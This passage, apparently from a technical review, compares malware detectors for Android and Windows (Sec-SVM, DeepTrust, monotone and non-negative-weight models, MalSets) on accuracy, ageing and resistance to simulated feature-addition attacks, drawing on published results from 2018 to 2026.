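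For Drebin and Sec-SVM, ranking the weights would have given the exact worst case. The genetic algorithm can miss it because it has to search more than a million features for useful ones. Sec-SVM's 15.0% is therefore an upper limit on what it would detect under the best attack with the same permitted changes. Some of its advantage over Drebin may also come from the limited number of rounds in the search, since the algorithm needs to happen on only a few useful features to evade a detector with large weights, but many to evade one with small weights.

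A linear detector's score still guides the search reliably, because each change moves the score by the same amount whatever else is on the list. DeepTrust's score can misdirect the search. Suppose the strong network gives a malware file a score of 0.80. One list of changes lowers this to 0.79. Another lowers it to 0.70, which gets the file past the first step, but the weak network then gives the file 0.95. The search receives scores of 0.79 and 0.95, so it ranks the first list higher, although the second has made more progress.

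Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues intend this effect, arguing that an attacker who can't tell which network produced a score will struggle to adapt. But someone with a copy of both networks could work on both scores at once and might do much better than the competition's search, so DeepTrust's true worst case could be well below 19.9%. The researchers also tuned their networks on files modified with the same budgets of 25, 50 and 100 changes, which may have fitted the networks to this particular kind of attack.

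Extending one of their experiments could show how much the misleading score matters. They placed an adversarially trained network in sequence with an ordinary one, without the anomaly detector. By the published rules, this sequence flags an app whenever either network gives it at least 0.5. A detector that reported the higher of the two scores would make the same decisions but give the attack's search better guidance. If the attack succeeded more often against that version, the difference would come from the search alone.

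In the experiment as run, the sequence detected 40.1% of malware after 25 changes, compared with 31.4% for the adversarially trained network alone. Its false positive rate rose from 1.06% to 1.66%, so part of the gain came from flagging more apps overall. After 100 changes, the two detection rates were almost equal, at 10.6% and 10.0%.

The same doubt applies to the real-app track, where DeepTrust lost only eight of its 979 detections. Its defence may be very strong, or the attack may have stopped making progress. The genetic algorithm there was also guided by the score, and it had fewer changes to choose from. DeepTrust resisted the simulated attack better than Drebin, Sec-SVM, SVM-CB and C-PCT on both tests, but it is unclear how much better it would do against an attacker who had studied each detector.

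### Ageing and evasion together

ELSA planned the competition as a series of rounds, but SaTML's *Competitions* page for the 2026 conference lists four other competitions, none of them on Android malware. The most direct follow-up is *REPLICANT*, by a different group (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026). It tested seven detectors, including an ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM, on apps from 2021 to 2024.

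They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for choices that lead to success. The attacker practised on a substitute detector, learning which pieces of code from harmless apps to add and when to submit the result. It then had 20 attempts per malware sample against the real detector and received only a verdict each time, without a score. For comparison, other attackers used the same pieces of code with different strategies. These are the shares of detected malware that got past the two SVMs when the substitute was of the same type as the target:

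| How the attacker chooses code | SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learned strategy | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Largest drop in the substitute's score first | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Random choices, kept if they lower the substitute's score | 84.0% | 73.5% |
| Random choices | 74.2% | 54.3% |

Bounded weights gave useful protection against an attacker who chose what to add at random, but almost none against one with a good substitute model. The attackers added whole pieces of code and could add more between attempts, which makes Sec-SVM easier to evade than a fixed budget of 25 changes does.

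The bound didn't slow ageing in this study either. In the first month after training, the SVM had an F1 of 81.7 out of 100 and Sec-SVM 78.7. Their drift scores over three years were 25.8 and 24.7, so both lost about the same proportion. These scores are much lower than in the competition, probably in part because McFadden and colleagues counted an app as malware if as few as two antivirus programs flagged it. Raising the threshold to four lowered the share of 2022 malware that the detectors missed from 64% to 47%.

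Evasion also becomes easier as detectors age. The learned attack succeeded on 70% of detected malware from the training year, 79% from the following year, 89% from two years later and 95% from three years later, averaged over all seven detectors and all kinds of substitute. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* describes a similar trend for apps from 2008 to 2020, using other detectors and attacks on feature vectors. Retraining on all earlier years reduced the loss of robustness but didn't remove it.

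For a linear detector, shrinking margins are a likely reason. In Angioni and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary SVM's average malware score kept falling and was below the threshold after ten months. If a file's margin falls from 1.1 to 0.5 and no weight is below −0.2, the minimum number of added features drops from six to three, even though the cap on the weights hasn't changed. A defender who calculates the guaranteed detection rate at launch should therefore repeat the calculation on recent malware.

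McFadden and colleagues also trained the detectors for 15 rounds on malware modified by either the learned attack or the greedy one that starts with the change that lowers the score most. They then tested the detectors against a new learned attacker with full access to the detector.

| Detector and training | Attack success | F1, first month | Drift score, three years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SVM, trained on greedy attacks | 99.9% | 80.7 | 25.7 |
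| SVM, trained on learned attacks | 9.8% | 73.7 | 25.0 |
| Sec-SVM, trained on greedy attacks | 48.4% | 68.3 | 28.9 |
| Sec-SVM, trained on learned attacks | 8.9% | 60.8 | 32.2 |

After greedy training, the attack succeeded half as often against Sec-SVM, which has bounded weights, as against the SVM. After training with the more varied learned attacks, both detectors were hard to evade, and bounding the weights added almost no protection. In ordinary detection, the training lowered first-month F1 by 18 points for Sec-SVM and eight for the SVM, although the hardened Sec-SVM did better over three years.

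This robustness depends on knowing which code the attacker will use. In another test, the researchers trained all seven detectors on half of the pieces of code. When attackers used the same half, the learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time on average. When they gained access to the other half, it succeeded 91.3% of the time. A weight limit covers every feature in advance, including those no simulated attack has used, but its guarantee is much weaker than the protection training offers against known code.

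A defender who retrains a detector on new apps must also retrain it against attacks. Monthly updates with 400 newly labelled apps raised the seven detectors' average drift score from 26.7 to 49.8, but attackers with full access still succeeded 98% of the time. When each update also included newly modified malware, the drift score was 49.0 and attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time. The 0.6% figure is optimistic because the attackers had learned their strategy beforehand and didn't adapt to the updated detectors. Against detectors hardened once and never updated, such fixed attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time, while attackers trained afresh on the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time.

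## Comparing with detectors whose score cannot fall when features are added

A lower limit of −0.2 on the weights forces an attacker to add more features, but with enough additions almost any file still evades detection. If the defender raises the limit to zero, no addition can lower the score, and researchers call such a detector monotone. It withstands every additive attack, but it cannot use any feature that an attacker could add as evidence that a file is harmless.

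### Setting the lower limit to zero

If no weight is below $-c$, an attacker must add at least $\lfloor m/c \rfloor + 1$ features to a file with margin $m$ to evade detection. For a fixed $m$, this minimum grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. At $c = 0$ no weight is negative, so the evasion count is infinite for every file the detector flags. The detection rate is then the same with or without an additive attack, however many features the attacker can add.

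Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, explain how such a detector decides. With a threshold of zero, the constant $b$ must be negative, or the detector would flag every file. It therefore flags a file when

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k x_k \ \ge\ |b|, \qquad w_k \ge 0$$

The detector adds up the suspicious features and checks whether they reach a fixed total. Training pushes the weights of harmless-looking features to zero, so these features can help set that total during training but don't affect the score of a new file.

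### A harmless app that the detector can't clear

Suppose the constant is −1 and the threshold is zero. Permission to send text messages has a weight of 0.7, and the call that reads the device's ID has a weight of 0.5. A malicious app with only these two features scores 0.2, so the detector flags it. A legitimate messaging app has both features, along with three that are common in harmless apps.

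| | Lower limit of −0.2 | Lower limit of zero |
|---|---:|---:|
| Constant | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Two suspicious features | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Three harmless-looking features | −0.6 | 0 |
| Score of the messaging app | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Flagged? | No | Yes |

Raising the threshold above 0.2 would clear the messaging app but also the malware. Retraining doesn't help either. The messaging app has every feature the malware has, so with any set of non-negative weights, its score is at least as high as the malware's. The detector could flag the malware without flagging the messaging app only if the malware had some suspicious feature that the app lacked.

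More flexible detectors have the same problem. If an attacker added the three harmless-looking features to the malware, its feature vector would be identical to the messaging app's. Any detector that keeps flagging the malware after every possible addition must therefore flag the messaging app too. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves more generally that any detector that withstands all the changes available to an attacker is equivalent to a monotone detector applied to suitably reprocessed features.

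Herzog and colleagues report that when a detector uses a list of 10,000 features, 32% of malware is like the malicious app above, in that some harmless app has all of its listed features. The share falls to 14% with 100,000 features and to 3% when the detector uses every string in an app. A longer feature list can therefore reduce the accuracy a detector loses by being monotonic.

### What earlier monotone detectors lost

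In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) measured how much this restriction reduces detection, using more than a million Windows programs from 2011 to 2014. For each of five dates, they trained detectors built from 1,000 decision trees on earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of the malware on average and the monotone one caught 61.9%. They called this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security.

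Some of this loss may come from using fewer features. The monotone detector used only eight of the 13 feature categories, because Incer and colleagues dropped those that attackers could change at will, such as network addresses. They didn't report how an ordinary detector performed on the reduced set, so the effect of monotonicity alone is unknown.

Incer and colleagues kept one sign of harmlessness, a digital signature from a trusted company, which malware authors can rarely obtain. They made the absence of each trusted signature a feature, so stripping a signature changes a 0 to a 1 and cannot lower the score. This works as long as attackers can't get the signature. McDonald and Spangler, of Microsoft, report that several malware families carried trusted certificates, in many cases because the attackers had impersonated legitimate businesses. Incer and colleagues accepted only well-known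 signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

A defender can also run an ordinary detector and a monotone one side by side and flag a file if either does. Incer and colleagues tried this, setting the monotone detector's false positive rate to about 0.5% so that the pair's rate stayed near 1%. Averaged over the five dates, the pair caught about 75% of unmodified malware, as much as the ordinary detector alone. The monotone detector caught 56% by itself, and adding features could not get that malware past the pair.

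Microsoft's antivirus product has used monotone detectors alongside ordinary ones since late 2018. McDonald and Spangler say that the monotone detectors catch less malware overall, but that one of them protects about 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught. However, Microsoft feeds the results of all its detectors into another model, and unless that model is carefully designed, a low score from an ordinary detector could outweigh a high score from a monotone one.

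The price of non-negative weights varies widely with the data. Fleshman and colleagues compared ordinary and non-negative logistic regression on Windows programs, described by which six-byte sequences they contain, and on two collections of email:

| Data | Additions that got every malicious file or spam message past the ordinary detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
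| Windows programs | 41 | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Email, 2006 | 7 | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Email, 2007 | 4 | 99.7% | 93.6% |

Adding features never worked against the non-negative versions, however many were added. On the Windows programs, these versions performed worse almost entirely because they missed more malware. The detection rate fell from 98.7% to 88.5%, while the share of alarms that were correct barely changed.

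On the original Drebin apps, forbidding negative weights reduced accuracy only slightly. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018) trained a neural network with only non-negative weights. It missed 6.29% of the malware, the same share as an ordinary network, but flagged 0.75% of harmless apps, compared with 0.21% for the ordinary network. He also tried penalizing negative weights instead of forbidding them, to recover some accuracy, but the best network trained this way was worse on every measure.

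### The features must only rise too

Non-negative weights protect a detector only if adding content to a file can't lower the value of any feature. Fleshman and colleagues discovered this with a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, when 0.6% of the malware got past it despite its non-negative weights. The network fills unused space after the end of a file with a special padding value, which it had learned to score as slightly suspicious. Appending content replaced some of the padding, so the score fell.

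*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* shows a larger effect with a widely used set of Windows features, some of which record the proportion of a file's bytes that have each value. Adding bytes of one value lowers the proportions of the others. Simulated attacks got 26.5% of malware past monotone decision trees that used these features, about the same as for ordinary trees. With 40 hand-picked features that are hard to lower, the attacks never succeeded against the monotone trees.

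Drebin's features are suitable in this respect, because adding code or permissions can turn a 0 into a 1 but never the reverse.

### Bounded and non-negative weights on recent apps

In 2026, Herzog and colleagues published the most direct comparison of Sec-SVM with monotone detectors. They used 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021, then updated it every month with labels for the 400 new apps whose classifications were least certain. They used the first six months of 2022 for tuning and reported results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

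The simulated white-box attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app, choosing at each step the piece that lowered the score most. One piece may add several features. The researchers used the recorded effect of each piece on an app's features instead of building the modified apps.

They measured ordinary performance by F1 on unmodified apps, often called clean F1. With $P$ for the share of alarms that are correct and $R$ for the detection rate,

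$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A detector that catches 30% of malware, and whose alarms are correct 60% of the time, has an F1 of 0.40, or 40 out of 100. In the table below, evasion is the share of initially detected malware that the attacker then got past the detector.

| Detector | Clean F1 | White-box evasion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drebin | 30.5 | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, weights within ±0.5 | 26.9 | 100% |
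| Linear, non-negative weights | 23.6 | 0% |
| Monotone decision trees | 23.9 | 0% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% |
| MalSets without the monotone constraint | 48.1 | 96.5% |

The monotone constraint reduced F1 by a similar proportion in both detectors, 20% for MalSets (the researchers' own detector) and 23% for the linear detector. MalSets scored higher under the constraint mainly because it scored much higher without it.

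All these F1 values are low, partly because of the data. The researchers counted an app as malware if as few as two antivirus programs flagged it, which includes many doubtful cases. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025), the work that produced this collection, compared two older collections covering the same years. Five detectors, including Drebin, had a higher F1 on the collection that required 15 antivirus programs to agree than on the one that required four, but the collections also drew their malware from different sources. The differences between detectors in the table are therefore more informative than the values themselves, though F1 doesn't hold the false positive rate fixed.

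The result looks worse for Sec-SVM than in any earlier test, because it detected less malware than Drebin and was just as easy to evade. It didn't do much better against weaker attackers.

| How the attacker chooses code | Drebin | Sec-SVM |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random, from all pieces | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| At random, from pieces that add a feature the detector uses | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| At random, keeping pieces that lower the score | 100% | 100% |
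| By a search guided by the detector's responses | 78.4% | 72.9% |

In McFadden and colleagues' tests, Sec-SVM resisted random additions better than Drebin, but those attackers had only 20 attempts. An attacker who can add up to 100 pieces can add far more features than are needed to evade a detector with weights bounded at ±0.5. If evading Drebin took two pieces and evading Sec-SVM took 20, the attack would still succeed 100% of the time against both. Herzog and colleagues also chose the bound for its F1 on clean data, so a tighter one might have forced the attacker to add more features. Their results show that Sec-SVM fails against an attacker with a very large budget, but not how it compares with Drebin when the budget is small.

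### When attacked apps enter retraining

An operator who retrains every month will eventually train on some of the modified malware. Herzog and colleagues simulated this by having the white-box attacker modify every malicious app from January 2022 onwards. In one version, the attacker stopped as soon as the detector classified the app as harmless. In the other, the attacker kept adding code until the detector was so confident in this classification that it probably wouldn't select the app for an analyst to label.

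| Detector | Evasion, attacker stops early | F1 | Evasion, attacker continues | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drebin | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Sec-SVM | 85.8% | 5.5 | 90.0% | 3.4 |
| Linear, non-negative weights | 0% | 23.6 | 0% | 23.6 |
| MalSets without the constraint | 24.5% | 36.7 | 24.5% | 30.3 |
| MalSets | 0% | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 |

Retraining helped Sec-SVM slightly and did not help Drebin. Bounded weights seem to have made retraining a little more effective, but Sec-SVM's F1 of 5.5 is still too low for practical use.

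The unconstrained version of MalSets recovered much more. If analysts see and label the attacked apps, the monotone constraint helps less than it appeared to in the first comparison. Removing it would raise F1 by about 10 points when nobody attacks and lower it by two to eight points when attackers modify all malware. But the simulated attacker used the same collection of code throughout. McFadden and colleagues found that detectors trained against one half of such a collection were easy to evade with the other half. A monotone detector is equally safe against code that nobody has seen before.

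### Why a sum loses evidence

A linear detector adds up the weights of an app's features, so harmless features can cancel suspicious ones. Suppose an app's one suspicious feature has a weight of 0.8. If an attacker adds four features with a weight of −0.2 each, the total is the same as for an app with no features the detector recognizes, even though the suspicious feature is still present.

Neural networks that use Drebin's features have the same weakness, because their first layer also computes weighted sums. When Herzog and colleagues restricted only the last layer of such a network to non-negative weights, the attack still succeeded every time, because added features could lower the sums in the first layer. Restricting every layer stopped the attack but reduced F1 from 37.5 to 13.1.

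### How MalSets works

MalSets takes the largest value where a linear detector would take a sum. It scores an app in four steps:

1. A text model from OpenAI converts each feature, such as the name of a permission, into a list of 3,072 numbers. Similar strings get similar numbers.
2. A small neural network converts each list into 200 numbers, called channels, none of them negative.
3. For each channel, MalSets keeps only the largest value among all the app's features.
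4. It multiplies the 200 largest values by non-negative weights and adds them up, together with a constant.

Here is a made-up app with three features and only two channels:

| Feature | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permission to send text messages | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Telephony hardware | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A web address | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Largest value | 2.0 | 1.2 |

With maxima of 2 and 1.2, weights of 0.7 and 0.5, and a constant of −1.5, the score is 1.4 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is above a threshold of zero. If an attacker adds a feature with the values 0.2 and 0.9, neither maximum changes and the score stays at 0.5. A feature with the values 0.5 and 1.6 raises the second maximum to 1.6 and the score to 0.7. Adding features can't lower the score because it can't lower either maximum and neither weight is negative. This follows from the arithmetic, whereas DeepTrust's measured robustness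 depends on how well a simulated attack searches.

Steps 3 and 4 are both necessary. The unconstrained version also keeps the largest values, but some of its channels have negative weights. An attacker can lower the score by adding features that raise those channels, and 96.5% of the detected malware evaded the detector this way.

### Where the higher F1 comes from

Taking the maximum also helps when there is no attack. If a detector adds up non-negative weights, a large harmless app with 100 slightly suspicious features can score as high as malware with one very suspicious feature. Taking the maximum prevents weak signals in the same channel from adding up.

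This explains only a small part of MalSets' lead, however. When Herzog and colleagues replaced the maximum in step 3 with a sum and kept everything else, F1 fell only from 38.4 to 36.3. With $v_j$ for the weight of channel $j$ and $\phi_j(s)$ for the value that string $s$ has in it, the score of that version is

$$b + \sum_{s}\Bigl[\,\sum_{j=1}^{200} v_j\,\phi_j(s)\Bigr]$$

The part in brackets is a fixed, non-negative number for each string, so this version is itself a linear detector with non-negative weights, but its F1 was almost 13 points higher than the other one's.

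The weaker detector learns a separate weight for each of 10,000 strings and ignores the rest, while the stronger one calculates a weight from the text of any string, even one absent from its training data. This difference could matter a great deal, since 85% of the distinct strings in the later apps don't occur in the apps from 2021.

They also differ in training. MalSets counts errors on malware more heavily because malware is rare, and it learns only from the new labels in each monthly update. Training MalSets with an older network's optimizer and loss lowered its F1 in the tuning months from 76.9 to 65.8.

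The text model may not be essential. A version that kept the maximum and the monotone constraint but replaced the text model with a fixed list of 100,000 features had an F1 of 40.5, slightly above MalSets. MalSets gave a better indication of which of its decisions were doubtful. These results suggest that a small, fast detector with non-negative weights need not lose as much performance as the F1 of 23.6 implies, though nobody has yet tested the new training method on a plain list of linear weights.

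### Removals, poisoning and a single dataset

A monotone detector gives no guarantee against an attacker who removes or disguises suspicious features. MalSets may be especially sensitive to this, because a single feature can determine a whole channel. In the example above, removing the permission to send text messages lowers the first maximum from 2.0 to 0.8 and the score from 0.5 to −0.34. The malware would then evade detection, although it might no longer work. Herzog and colleagues do not test such removals.

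A tight upper limit on a linear detector's weights would force the attacker to remove more features to evade detection. The non-negative detector in the 2026 comparison had an upper weight limit of 2, so removing a single feature could in principle be enough.

Monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning either. An attacker could publish harmless apps full of suspicious features, so that the detector learns to give those features less weight at the next update. The retraining experiment didn't test this. Its attacker tried only to lower the current score, which adding features can't do against a monotone detector.

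All the 2026 results come from one collection of apps from one store. The arithmetic behind the 0% evasion holds for any collection, but the loss of F1 may differ in others, since losses varied widely in the 2018 studies.

### When a finite bound may be better

The choice of detector depends partly on how much malware attackers modify. In Incer and colleagues' tests, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of unmodified malware, while the monotone detector caught 61.9%. Even if the ordinary detector caught no modified malware, it would still catch more overall as long as attackers modified less than about 17% of all malware. A bounded detector that keeps most of the ordinary detection rate and still catches some modified malware would raise this threshold.

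A finite bound also makes sense if attackers can add only a few features, for instance because larger changes tend to break the app or would be noticed by another check. Protecting against unlimited additions would then be wasteful. *More Is Never Less* uses a budget of 100 pieces of code, so it doesn't test this case.

If each feature has its own weight limits, the defender can also set the lower limit to zero only for features that attackers can easily add. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) takes a related approach to PDF files, which have a tree-like structure. It describes full monotonicity as too strong a requirement and instead proposes guarantees against insertions in a limited number of branches.

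Another compromise limits the total effect of all the features that are easy to add. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) describes a property of this kind, under which easy changes may affect borderline files but must not clear a file that the detector confidently classifies as malicious. In a linear detector, the defender could require the negative weights of all easily added features to sum to at least −0.5. Malware with a margin of 0.5 or more could then not evade detection through any number of such additions. The messaging app from the earlier example could still be cleared, because three harmless-looking features with weights of −0.1 each would lower its score from 0.2 to −0.1. Malware with a margin of 0.2 could evade detection in the same way.
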